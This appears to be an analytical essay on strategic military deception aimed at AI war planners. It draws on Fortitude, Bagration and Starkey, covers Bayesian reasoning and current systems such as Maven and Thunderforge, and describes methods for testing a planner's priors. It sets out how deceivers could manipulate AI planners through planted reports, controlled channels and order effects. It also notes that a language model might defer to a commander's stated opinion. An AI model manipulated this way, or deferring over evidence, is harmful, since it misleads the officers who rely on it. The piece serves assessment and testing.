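# Strategic Deception Against AI Military Planners

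## What a strategic deception must achieve and what an AI planner is

Strategic deception is a planned effort to make an enemy command commit its forces wrongly by giving it false beliefs about where, when or in what strength an attack will come. The best-known modern case is Operation Fortitude, which the Allies used in 1944 to persuade the German command that the main invasion of France would land at Calais rather than in Normandy. They had to mislead a commander and his staff, the officers who gather intelligence, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft plans. Several armed forces now use AI systems for parts of this staff work. Is an enemy that relies on an AI model for its war plans easier or harder to fool than one that relies on officers?

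### See, think, do

US Army manuals divide a deception into three steps, called "see, think, do". The target sees something, draws a conclusion from it, and then moves its forces or keeps them in place. *Deception Through Perception* (Edmondson, 2020) illustrates the steps with Homer's wooden horse. The Trojans saw the horse on the beach, concluded that the Greeks had left in defeat, and brought it into the city. If they had believed the story but left the horse where it stood, the deception would have failed.

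The US Joint Staff defines military deception by its result: the deceiver misleads enemy decision-makers so that they take "specific actions or inactions" that help the deceiver's mission. Monroe's *Deception* (2012) reproduces a list from a 1948 Army training memorandum of what a deceiver may want the enemy to do. Some entries are actions, such as committing reserves too early and in the wrong place, stretching troops too thin, or becoming exhausted by preparing defences. Others are inactions, such as keeping reserves in place while the real offensive begins. Monroe also describes a brigade commander in Vietnam who had to lend out two battalions and feared that the Viet Cong would exploit the gap. He had support troops pose as the advance parties of another division and spread a rumour that this division was taking over the area. The deception succeeded because the Viet Cong went into hiding,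 regardless of what any of them believed about the new division.

A deceiver plans the chain backward, deciding first what the enemy should do, then what the enemy would have to think to do it, and finally what to show him. The middle step produces the deception story, the false account of the deceiver's plans that he wants the enemy to piece together. The last step requires channels, the routes by which information reaches the enemy, such as agents, radio intercepts, satellite images and news reports. Dummy tanks, for example, have no effect if no satellite or scout passes over them. Monroe points out that many signs of an army's activity never reach the enemy, because no channel carries them or because they get garbled on the way.

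Edmondson puts most weight on the final link. The deceiver has to reach somebody with the authority to move large forces, which meant Hitler in 1944 and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in 1973, when Egypt concealed its coming attack across the Suez Canal. If he convinces someone without that authority, the enemy may do nothing or may do something nobody foresaw. A model that drafts plans lacks that authority, so the false picture has to pass through the model and then through the officer who reads its output. Deceiving the model is enough if the officer simply trusts the output, but if he checks it against other evidence, the story can fail at either point.

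The potential gain from deception is large. Monroe cites a survey of 122 battles by Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, in which the two sides lost about equal numbers of men when there was no surprise, but defenders lost five men for every attacker lost when there was. These figures are for surprise, which deception is only one way to achieve, and attackers who achieve surprise may well have better armies in other respects too.

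In 1982, the researchers Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig distinguished two types of deception. A misleading deception makes the enemy confident of one wrong answer. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, false American radio traffic gave the impression that Admiral Halsey's fleet was still near the Solomon Islands, which helped the Americans ambush the Japanese fleet. An ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the enemy unsure which of several answers is right, so that they delay or spread their forces. For instance, an attacker who gathers landing craft opposite three beaches gives the defender reason to guard all three, which leaves each weakly defended. According to Monroe, a misleading deception always requires the deceiver to both hide the truth and display a falsehood, while hiding alone can be enough to create ambiguity.

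The difference matters for judging an AI planner because a model that resists one type of deception may not resist the other. A model that always spreads its probabilities over several possibilities would be hard to mislead, but its user might respond by spreading troops too thinly, as an ambiguity-increasing deception intends. A model that always commits to its single best guess would be less likely to cause that response but easier to mislead.

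### Three kinds of AI planner

An AI planner uses a trained model to turn reports and sensor data into an estimate of the enemy and a recommended plan. These planners differ considerably in how they work and in what a deceiver can exploit.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. As a planner, it takes in intelligence summaries, intercepted messages, orders and doctrine, mostly as text, and writes an estimate of what the enemy intends, several courses of action (candidate plans) and a draft order. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is an example. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wanted a tool that could summarise large volumes of planning information,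 find patterns in it, draft operations plans and orders, and run candidate plans through automated wargames to compare their advantages and risks.

A self-play planner starts with little more than the rules of a game. It plays an enormous number of games against copies of itself, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts its network towards the moves that won. To select a move, it searches through possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and returns the move with the best prospects. DeepMind built AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go, in this way. Such a planner takes in a position, which is a structured description of which units stand where and with what resources, and puts out a move or a probability for each available move. It can't use prose reports until somebody converts them into a position. It also needs a simulator of the war it is to fight, and its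 expectations about the opponent come from playing opponents that resemble itself. In chess both players see the whole board, but a military planner has to search over many positions that the enemy might be in. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement of Thunderforge mentions language models, simulations and wargaming with software agents, but no self-play training, and most of what researchers know about self-play planners under deception comes from games.

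Data fusion means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of what is where. A fusion system takes in satellite and drone images, radar tracks and intercepted signals, and produces a map or list of objects, usually with a type, a location and a degree of confidence for each. It does not recommend a plan. Its output goes to a language model, a self-play planner or a human staff, and any mistakes in it carry over into their work unless they also receive the raw reports. Here, too, the test of a decoy is whether the system mistakes it for a real tank.

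The designs can overlap. *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes how Chinese researchers used language-model agents to run the analysis of satellite images. During one port-monitoring experiment, a target-recognition model failed because its processors were busy, and the platform diagnosed the fault and switched to a different model without human help. This is convenient, but it also means that a dummy ship might be examined by different models on the same day. One of the researchers described larger-scale deployment in real conditions as future work.

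Deceiving any of these planners through what it observes, such as a dummy camp or a planted message, is different from corrupting its training data or stored files. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis creates opportunities for such data corruption.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

Military reliance on AI has gone furthest in targeting. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and shortens the process from finding a target to striking it. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000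 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. Both men were promoting the system, and a count of targets struck does not show how many were correctly identified.

*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This can make deception harder to detect. When several systems process the same reports separately, a disagreement between them can warn that a report is false, but a single shared picture gives no such warning.

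The evidence on drafting courses of action comes from newer and less settled tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War) launched Agent Network. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the network's software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs it with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists operational planning and "predictive targeting" among the intended uses. Testing and operational evaluation were still to come at the time of the launch.

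The US Army tried out its experimental planner, COA-GPT, at Fort Irwin in California in July. Officers convey their intent partly by drawing on a shared map, and the system generates courses of action for them to compare. The aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

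A strategic deception would target campaign planning, because the campaign plan determines where the main body and the reserves are positioned. Thunderforge is the American system closest to that work. When the Defense Innovation Unit awarded the contract to Scale AI in March 2025, it expected the first deployments, at the Indo-Pacific and European Commands, to support campaign development and the allocation of resources across a whole theatre. The latest report on the system, *Media Monitor* (2026), summarises an item promoting a Scale AI guide for senior commanders. By its account, both commands now use the technology, and planning teams in a test by an unnamed research organisation finished their mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. These are a vendor's claims, and even if accurate, they cover speed and quality in an ordinary exercise and don't show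 how the teams would have performed if given false information. The guide treats adversarial manipulation as a risk to manage, along with automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it.

China has shown comparable systems, again mostly for strikes. Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) describes a planning system that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources. 彭's *解放軍為協調大規模空襲推出新AI 自動排序攻擊目標、分配作戰任務* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the same system schedules the waves of an attack and covers every step from choosing a target to assessing the damage. An earlier product from the state arms maker Norinco uses live drone data to model the battlefield, track targets and devise strike plans. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* (2025) reports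 that Norinco's promotional video showed nearly all of this happening without people, except for the command to fire. Armies and manufacturers choose what to put on display, so these accounts are more reliable as evidence of what they hope to build than of what they actually use.

Bresnick and Probasco write that Russia and Israel are also adopting such decision aids, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. An enemy could therefore have a planner worth deceiving without having built it.

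According to official accounts, people still make the important decisions. The Pentagon promises that humans keep authority over targeting decisions in Agent Network, and the manager of COA-GPT, Amar Marathe, denies that the Army is replacing soldiers. There is no reason to doubt that a person gives the final order, but an officer who chooses among drafts decides less than one who writes them, and he may never see the reports that the software ranked as unimportant. In targeting, with hundreds of strikes a day, officers presumably have little time to reconsider. A campaign plan takes longer and is reviewed by more people. The realistic target for a strategic deception in late 2026 is therefore a human staff that relies on a model's picture of the situation and its draft plans. How far deceiving the model also deceives the staff depends on how much the officers check.

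### Priors and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical form of the chain's middle link, the step from what the target sees to what it concludes. A prior is the probability given to a possibility before new evidence arrives. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if one possibility is true than if the other is. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

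Suppose a defender expects an attack in either the north or the south and gives the north a prior probability of 25%. A scout then reports bridging equipment massing in the north. Such a report is six times as likely before a northern attack as before a southern one.

The odds on the north are (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × 6 = 2, or two to one, so the probability of the north is 2 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 67%.

If the equipment is a set of dummies and the real attack will come in the south, the deceiver has moved the estimate a long way, but he succeeds only if it passes the defender's threshold for acting. A defender who shifts his reserves only at 80% will leave them where they are. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise the odds to twelve to one, or 92%, and the reserves would go north. Deceivers prefer a story that the enemy already half believes, because he then needs less evidence to act.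 Had the defender started from a prior of 60%, the first report alone would have taken him to 90%.

Both types of deception can be described with likelihood ratios. To mislead, the deceiver supplies reports with high likelihood ratios in favour of the wrong answer. To increase ambiguity, he keeps the estimate from reaching the threshold, either by supplying reports that cancel one another or by hiding the informative ones so that only reports with a ratio near one get through.

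Neither a language model nor a colonel necessarily carries out this multiplication. An observer can still get the planner's estimate before and after a report and divide the later odds by the earlier. The result is the likelihood ratio that the planner in effect gave the report. The correct ratio depends on the enemy. The six in the example assumes an enemy that seldom builds dummy bridges. If the enemy builds them often, the ratio for the same report should be much closer to one.

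## How deception worked against human staffs

In the spring of 1944, the German command in France knew that an invasion was coming but not where or when. With Operation Fortitude, the Allies tried to mislead it about both. British intelligence had written many of the reports the command was receiving from Britain, and the command did not know this. The operation simulated threats to Norway in the north and, under the name Fortitude South, to the Pas-de-Calais, the French coast around Calais.

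### Fortitude South

The planners began with the Germans' existing belief that the Allies would probably land at Calais. Calais lies at the narrowest part of the Channel, and a landing there offered the shortest crossing, the best air cover, several good ports and the most direct route into Germany. *Weaving the Tangled Web* (Rein, 2018), a US Army collection of case studies, reports that German staffs considered it both the most likely landing site and the most dangerous. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the army group on the Channel coast, had put about eighteen divisions in the Calais sector under the Fifteenth Army and only five in Normandy. According to *Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998), Hitler, his chief of operations Alfred Jodl and the commander in the West, Gerd von Rundstedt, had all named Calais as the landing site.

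The deception story had two parts. Before the Normandy landing, the Germans were to believe that the main attack would strike Calais around mid-July. Afterwards, they were to believe that the landing was a feint meant to draw forces away from Calais, and that the main attack was still to come there. The second part mattered more, because the Allies could not hide the landing once it had happened. Allied planners estimated that they needed fourteen days to get enough troops ashore to go on the offensive, and the German reserves had to stay where they were during that time.

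The Allies needed a second army to make the threat of a second landing believable. German intelligence already knew of an American headquarters in England that handled training and administration. The deception staff turned it, on paper, into the First US Army Group, stationed in the south-east opposite Calais, and gave the command to George Patton, whom the Germans considered the most daring Allied general. Patton was available because, as Tavares (2001) writes in *Operation Fortitude*, he had made himself "unemployable" by slapping two shell-shocked soldiers. The Allies publicly welcomed newly arrived American and Canadian units into the group, then quietly moved them to the real invasion force, leaving paperwork behind for spies to find.

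From 24 April, small radio teams imitated the traffic of an army group of 150,000 men. They started with scripts and later sent lightly edited copies of real messages from the actual landing force, commanded by Bernard Montgomery. Montgomery's units avoided using radio as far as possible and relied on telephone lines and messengers. German listeners in France therefore heard what sounded like routine army traffic. *Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002) reports that some of the messages dealt with soldiers' pay problems and emergency leave.

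The Allies assembled hundreds of dummy landing craft around Dover. It is doubtful how much these decoys (objects that imitate real units or weapons) contributed to the deception. German aircraft seldom got over England to take photographs, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *D-Day's Bodyguard of Lies* (2024) mentions lasting scepticism that the Germans ever saw the inflatable equipment. Donovan does write that they bombed and shelled a fake oil depot near Dover. Rundstedt did notice where the Allies were dropping real bombs. Allied aircraft flew about four bombing sorties against the Calais area for each one against Normandy, and on 29 May he cited this imbalance in a report that again named Calais as the target of the main attack.

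Agents supplied the details. By the end of 1941, MI5, the British security service, had identified every German spy in Britain and had many of them working for it. A committee decided which true facts each agent could send to keep the Germans' trust. The most valuable agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo. He had offered himself to the Germans as a spy in the hope of working for the British, and for nine months he sat in Lisbon and invented reports "from England" using a map, a guidebook and a couple of reference works. MI5 eventually brought him to London, where he ran a network of 27 fictional sub-agents. When a report turned out to be false, he could blame a sub-agent and disown him.

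The agents also confirmed one another's reports. In late April Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, although one was in Wales and the other in Wiltshire. A few days later Brutus, a Polish officer who also worked for MI5, reported the same, and German intelligence took this for independent confirmation.

The Allies could check whether the Germans believed all this, because British codebreakers were reading messages that German services enciphered on the Enigma machine. When the German intelligence station in Madrid passed Garbo's reports on to Berlin, the British read them again, along with the German assessment. This process, which Tavares calls a "closed loop", let them build on what the Germans had accepted and have agents take back what the Germans had doubted.

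MI5 even let Garbo warn the Germans of the landing. He told Madrid to stand by for an urgent message at three in the morning on 6 June, too late for the defenders to use it. Madrid did not forward the message until 6.08, after the bombardment had begun. The warning still strengthened his reputation just before he sent his most important report. Shortly before midnight on 8 June he wrote that Normandy was a diversion and that the next attack would probably come at Calais. Hitler had the report by ten the following evening. At 7.30 a.m. on 10 June he cancelled the orders sending reinforcements to Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division. Bacon dates the cancellation to 11 June.

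### How much of the delay Fortitude caused

In May 1944 German intelligence counted 79 divisions in Britain, when there were 52. Tavares also gives a German estimate of 90 divisions available for the invasion, when there were 44, and Hitler told the Japanese ambassador at the end of May that the Allies had more than ninety. By either count, the Germans overestimated Allied strength by at least 50%. About eight divisions landed in Normandy on the first day, so the Allies seemed to have plenty left for a second landing.

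The Germans counted 27 divisions too many. Bacon attributes the error mainly to Patton's army group, but that group had only eleven divisions on paper. Another eight belonged to an invented army in Scotland. Part of the error predated Fortitude, because in 1943 the Germans already believed there were 51 divisions when there were 17.

The Fifteenth Army stayed near Calais until 25 July, seven weeks after the landing. Bacon writes that the Germans held back nineteen divisions in Belgium and Holland, some of them understrength. Tavares counts seven, but he includes only divisions fit for attack. Many of those on the coast existed only to man fortifications. As late as 8 July Hitler told his commanders that the enemy would probably attempt a second landing in the Fifteenth Army's sector.

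Most accounts give Fortitude much of the credit for this delay. Tavares goes furthest, writing that the deception "quite possibly" cost Germany the war. Some of the praise comes from participants such as Roger Hesketh, who directed the double-agent reporting on Eisenhower's staff and wrote a history of the operation that Tavares and others rely on. The Irregular Warfare Initiative reports a rival view that blames incompetent German espionage instead, though its writers think the deception at least contributed.

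German reserves might have stayed put or arrived late for other reasons. Allied bombers had attacked the bridges and railways that led from Calais to Normandy. An agent in Stockholm whom the British did not control had come to the same conclusion as Garbo, so Hitler might have cancelled his order without Garbo's report. The Germans had also expected the invasion at Calais before Fortitude began.

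This last objection is strong for the months before the landing but much weaker for the weeks after it. A commander who had general reasons to expect a landing at Calais would have had to reconsider on 6 June unless he also believed that the Allies had another army waiting, and Garbo, Brutus and the radio teams gave him grounds to believe they did.

The evidence did not convince every German commander. Rommel noticed that German reconnaissance aircraft could fly easily over south-eastern England, while the air defences further west along the south coast were almost impenetrable. By late May he expected the landing in Normandy and asked for three armoured divisions to be moved towards it. Rundstedt and Hitler still expected the landing at Calais, and Rommel did not get the divisions.

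### Operation Bagration

While the Fifteenth Army waited for Patton, the Red Army attacked Army Group Centre, the German force in Belorussia. This offensive, Operation Bagration, opened on 22 June 1944 and relied heavily on maskirovka, the Soviet practice of concealment, imitation, feints and disinformation. By then, maskirovka was part of the plan for every major Soviet operation. Borisov (2024) explains in *Maskirovka* that Russian theorists now tend to use the word only for concealment and call deception in general *obman*.

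As in France, the Germans already expected the attack in the wrong place. The largest Soviet offensives of the previous winter had been in Ukraine, and all five Soviet tank armies were still there in April. *Analysis of Deep Attack Operations* (Connor, 1987) reports that German intelligence treated the location of the tank armies as one of its best signs of where the Soviets would attack next. An attack from northern Ukraine towards the Baltic would also have cut off Army Group Centre in one operation, and it was what the German generals would have done in the Soviets' place. The Soviet leadership had considered this plan but rejected it as beyond the Red Army's ability. Yet the Germans stationed 80 to 85% of their tank and motorised divisions on the Eastern Front south of the Pripet Marshes, the belt of swamp between Belorussia and Ukraine.

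The Soviet high command had to reinforce the four army groups in Belorussia without disturbing this belief. It was bringing up more than 400,000 men, 3,000 tanks and assault guns, and 10,000 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers. An order of 29 May, which Rein reproduces in part, allowed movement only at night or in weather too bad for flying. New units stayed at least fifty kilometres behind the front until the last week and took up their attack positions only in the final night or two. Trains brought their loads forward in darkness and returned by day, disguised to hide that they were empty. Newly arrived artillery kept silent. Tank officers who went forward to look at the ground had to leave their distinctive uniforms behind. Staff officers inspected the camouflage from the air and reported to Moscow every evening.

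Other troops gave the Germans misleading signs to observe. In Ukraine the headquarters of the tank armies kept up their usual radio traffic, although the armies had few tanks left after the winter and one of them, the Fifth Guards Tank Army, had secretly gone north. German listeners could use the radio traffic to locate a headquarters but not to count its tanks. The Soviet command also ordered a simulated offensive with eight or nine divisions on the southern part of the front, and another near the Baltic. In Belorussia itself the front-line troops dug defensive positions and laid dummy minefields as if they meant to stay. These measures took time, and moving by night slowed the railways so much that Stalin postponed the attack from 14 to 23 June.

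The Germans detected some of the Soviet build-up despite the concealment, but concluded that it was for a supporting attack. In late May the intelligence staff of Army Group Centre detected parts of a Soviet army that had just arrived opposite it, and its war diary recorded further build-ups throughout June. On 30 May the army high command moved a panzer corps from Army Group Centre to the south, leaving the army group with almost no mobile reserve. Reinhard Gehlen, who headed army intelligence for the Eastern Front, had predicted a "calm summer" for the army group.

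Along the whole Eastern Front, the Soviets had about 1.7 times as many men as the Germans and their allies, and 1.6 times as many tanks and assault guns. Against Army Group Centre, Rein gives ratios of 2.5 to one in men, 2.9 to one in artillery and 4.3 to one in tanks and assault guns, rising to ten to one or more in the breakthrough sectors. The ratio for men looks too high, since the volume's own totals of about 1.4 million and 850,000 give 1.6 to one. The concentration of armour shows more clearly what the Soviets had managed to hide. By the Hoover Institution's count, the offensive destroyed 28 of the 34 divisions in three of the army group's armies.

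Deception doesn't account for all of this. On 20 May the army group's commander, Ernst Busch, asked Hitler for permission to withdraw to a shorter line. Hitler accused him of being one more general who was always looking over his shoulder, and Busch never questioned him again. His troops had to hold a string of towns near the front as fortresses, where the Soviets surrounded them. The National Interest's *Operation Bagration* adds that German headquarters often ignored warnings from subordinates, and that the high command did not recognise the threat until the third day. Even with an accurate forecast, Busch would probably have lost many divisions because of the orders to hold those towns.

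### Operation Starkey and Fortitude North

The Allies had tried a similar deception about almost the same stretch of coast nine months before Normandy, and it had failed. In Operation Starkey, in September 1943, they pretended to prepare a landing at Boulogne, near Calais. They wanted to take pressure off the fighting in Sicily and Russia and to draw the German air force into a large battle.

The commanders who were supposed to make the threat look real were unwilling to commit the forces the planners wanted. The planners asked the US Eighth Air Force for 2,300 heavy-bomber sorties in two weeks. Its commander, Ira Eaker, replied that it had flown only 5,356 combat sorties in the previous eight months, and he got the firm commitment cut to 300, though his force eventually flew 1,841 with the help of units still in training. The Royal Navy refused to risk two battleships as bait. When some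 thirty ships finally sailed towards Boulogne, neither the German navy nor the air force responded. The Germans had meanwhile moved ten divisions out of northern France.

Rundstedt, the local commander, believed in the landing and was angry to lose those divisions. His belief made no difference because the high command decided where they went, and it did not expect an invasion in 1943. Bacon blames much of the failure on thin resources, since a major British landing without battleships was hard to believe. The high command's expectations probably mattered at least as much. By the following spring those expectations had changed, and a feigned threat to the same coast worked.

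Fortitude North is harder to judge. The Allies invented an army in Scotland that seemed to threaten Norway, and the Germans kept twelve divisions in Norway through the summer of 1944. But they had kept twelve there in 1943 too, and Hitler had long feared for Norway, which he called the "zone of destiny" of the war. Tavares reports that some of the German radio units that should have overheard the invented army had gone to Finland to listen to the Russians. Donovan credits the operation with tying up 27 divisions in Norway and Denmark, whereas Bacon counts 18 in the whole of Scandinavia. Judging how many of them the deception held in place requires knowing how many Hitler would otherwise have sent to France.

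### Rules drawn from the cases

Magruder's principle holds that it is easier to maintain an enemy's existing belief than to give him a new one. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 paraded a small garrison at Yorktown in front of a much larger Union army, whose commander already tended to overestimate his opponents. Fortitude South and Bagration both fit the principle, as does the failure of Starkey, which required the high command to believe in an invasion it did not expect that year.

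A deceiver who builds on what the enemy already believes needs less false evidence and can survive leaks more easily. Army Group Centre, for example, saw part of the Soviet build-up but interpreted it to fit its existing expectations.

Bacon cites a 1980 CIA study of 131 past battles, which found that deceivers who exploited existing beliefs achieved surprise 96% of the time. Barton Whaley had already concluded in his book *Stratagem* (1969) that the deceiver nearly always succeeds, however experienced his victim is in deception.

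These rates are almost certainly too high. A successful deception becomes part of the history of a famous victory, while one that the enemy never noticed, or that its own side called off, leaves little trace. Suppose commanders attempted 200 deceptions and half of them worked. If historians recorded all 100 successes but only four of the failures, the recorded success rate would be 100 ÷ 104, or 96%, instead of 50%.

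Hindsight adds to the problem, because once we know that a staff was surprised, we can easily find some earlier belief that the deceiver could have exploited. Rein acknowledges that the volume's twelve case studies are of successful deceptions, so a planner can use them to learn how deception works but not to estimate how often it succeeds.

R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence during the war, formulated the rule that deception becomes harder as the enemy gains channels of information, but that the enemy is more likely to believe it if the deceiver controls more of those channels. In 1944 the Germans learned about Britain mostly from agents and intercepted radio. The Allies completely controlled the agents and largely controlled the radio traffic, and their fighters kept most reconnaissance aircraft away.

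Several controlled channels are persuasive together because the victim thinks they are independent. A German officer might think that a report of Patton's army is four times as likely if the army exists as if it doesn't. If he receives such reports from Garbo, Brutus and radio interception and treats them as independent, he multiplies the three ratios and concludes that the reports together are 64 times as likely if the army exists.

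4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Starting from even odds, he is now about 98% sure that the army exists. But a single deception organisation produced all three reports, and it would have done so whether or not the army existed. The correct likelihood ratio for the three together is therefore close to one, and he should still be at about 50%.

Vego (2002) writes in *Operational Deception in the Information Age* that the deceiver needs feedback on what the enemy believes, and that the false evidence needs time to reach a commander who can act on it. The deceiver also has to show restraint, because a grossly exaggerated force in one theatre can give the deception away. Bacon recommends releasing the story in fragments, arguing that people scrutinise information that comes easily but trust a conclusion they had to work for.

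### Causes that depend on people and causes that do not

Some of these deceptions succeeded because of how people behave in organisations. Busch stopped arguing because he feared Hitler. The Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, was feuding with the Nazi Party's security service, which absorbed it in the first half of 1944, when Germany most needed to know about the invasion. Pride also contributed. The Germans were certain that nobody could read Enigma, and Tavares describes a general disdain among them for intelligence work. Garbo's controller in Madrid presumably also had a professional stake in his best agent. After the war, the controller told Garbo that the service had believed in him to the end.

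Human attention also fails. In early 1942 the Germans jammed British radar a little more each day, and the British grew so used to it that they did not realise their radar was nearly useless. German warships then escaped up the Channel. On the night before the Normandy landing, Rommel was at home for his wife's birthday, and many of the senior officers in Normandy had left for a war game.

An AI planner has no career to protect and takes no leave, but some of these faults may still affect it indirectly, for instance if officers hold back reports that would annoy their commander. A language model trained to satisfy its users might also defer to a commander's stated opinion, much as Busch did, and testers can check for this. A slow change like the radar jamming could fool any software that learns what is normal from recent data.

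Other causes would have affected any reasoner in the German position. Geography alone made Calais a sensible guess. The German generals in the East expected the attack they would have made themselves, and a self-play planner, trained against opponents like itself, could make the same mistake. When the enemy controls most of the intelligence channels, good reasoning can't replace the missing facts, although it can lower confidence in the reports. A machine can also mistakenly count linked reports as independent evidence as easily as a human officer can.

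The Fortitude story was also hard to refute because it predicted much of what the Germans would see anyway. It included a large landing in Normandy, so the landing itself was about as likely if the story was true as if it was false.

The two possible mistakes were also not equally harmful. Suppose that leaving Calais open to a real landing would have done the Germans three times as much harm as keeping troops there for nothing. If p is the probability of a second landing, holding the troops back makes sense whenever 3p > 1 − p, or p is above 25%, so even a careful planner who only half believed in Patton's army would have held them back.

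The passing weeks were also little evidence against the story, which put the Calais landing about 45 days after Normandy, or around 21 July. Until then, anyone who believed the story would expect no second attack. The Germans kept the Fifteenth Army in place until 25 July.

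## Finding out what the planner expects before any report arrives

Fortitude built on a belief the Germans already held, in line with Magruder's principle. To judge whether a deceiver could do the same to an AI planner, an assessor needs to know the probabilities the planner assigns to the enemy's options before any report arrives. The model's owner can get these by querying it directly, as often as he likes, whereas the Allies had to piece together German expectations from decrypted messages.

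### Where the expectations come from

A language model gets most of its expectations from its training text, which mixes histories, news, military manuals and novels. If most writers on a possible war describe a landing on the same two beaches, the model will tend to favour those beaches, even if the writers were copying one another. Published doctrine has a similar effect. If an army's manuals recommend the narrowest crossing, the enemy's planner will expect an attack there, and the army can then attack somewhere else.

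Records of real battles might be a better guide, but they are scarce. Enemy deception and gaps in sensor coverage also skew military data, according to *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A database of what staffs believed at the time may even record a successful deception as fact.

The officers who set up the planner also give it instructions. A one-sentence instruction to treat the northern coast as the main threat may affect the planner's expectations more than everything it has read about that coast.

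A planner trained by self-play, against copies of itself, will give almost no probability to a manoeuvre that those copies never learned to use. A tester can measure what the planner expects by setting up a position, hiding the enemy's deployment from it and recording the probability the network gives to each enemy move.

### Asking without intelligence

When the planner is a language model, the tester gives it the map, the forces on both sides, the season and a list of the enemy's options, but no reports of what the enemy is doing. He asks for a probability for each option, including "no attack" and "something else", adding up to 100%. He tests the complete system, with the instructions and files it would have in service, and opens a new session for every question so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Nobody can question a human staff this way, because officers remember their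 earlier answers.

He then repeats the question with changes that should make no difference, such as a new order of options, different wording or invented place names. Order and wording can greatly affect the answer. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models given the same observations in different orders could reach different conclusions, while a standard statistical method reached the same final state every time.

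Giving places invented names helps separate what the planner infers from the map and what it had already learned about the real place. Suppose it assigns a coast a probability of 85% when the coast is called Calais and 60% when it has an invented name. The odds fall from 5.7 to 1.5, so the name has as much effect as a report with a likelihood ratio of nearly four.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the average probability of a northern attack over twenty runs.

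| Version of the question | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Real names, north listed first | 71% | 92% |
| Real names, south listed first | 69% | 52% |
| Invented names, north listed first | 70% | 88% |
| Invented names, south listed first | 70% | 48% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |
| Range | 69–71% | 48–92% |

Planner A consistently puts the chance of a northern attack at 70%. Planner B's estimate averages 70% too, but it moves by 40 points depending on which option is listed first. Suppose the staff sends its reserves north when the estimate reaches 80%, and the deceiver can plant one report that is twice as likely to appear if a northern attack is coming as if it isn't. The report raises planner A's estimate from 70% to 82%, and the reserves move. With planner B, the reserves may go north without any report, or the report may raise the estimate only from 48% to 65%, which is too low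 to move them. The deceiver can therefore predict the report's effect on A but not on B. But B's unpredictability does little to help its owner, because the order of the options can decide where the reserves go.

Differences of a point or two between a model's stated probabilities mean little. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), several models each gave 13,056 probabilities, and those that wrote their answers as text used fewer than a hundred distinct values. The models judged biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug suppresses a certain gene, first with no evidence, to measure their priors, and then with up to sixteen experimental results. Half the hypotheses were true, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol gave probabilities that were too low overall. An instruction to start from 50% reduced this bias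 a little but made the models worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. A planner's owner who finds an awkward prior therefore can't assume that adding an instruction will correct it.

The tester should also ask for a plan, because the planner's recommendations may have little to do with the probabilities it states. If it assigns the north a 70% probability but sends the reserves south without giving a reason, the plan will matter more to the deceiver than the probability.

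### Whether the first estimate resists later evidence

A planner's prior expectation is more useful to a deceiver if the planner keeps it when the evidence changes. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this with small logical puzzles about made-up things with names like "Kitylu", so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. Each puzzle stated some general rules and then added one fact at a time, and after each fact the model had to answer whether a conclusion still held. On the harder of the two types of puzzle, after GPT-5.1 had answered "yes", it was right about 97% of the time when the new fact supported that answer, but only 3.5% of the time when the new fact should have overturned it.

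Seventeen of nineteen combinations of model and puzzle type showed a significant bias of this kind. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the contrary facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself in only 20% of those cases. When Qwen3-32B was allowed to reason at length before answering, its gap between supporting and contrary facts shrank from 67 percentage points to one. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people on the same puzzles, so the results don't show whether officers would do better.

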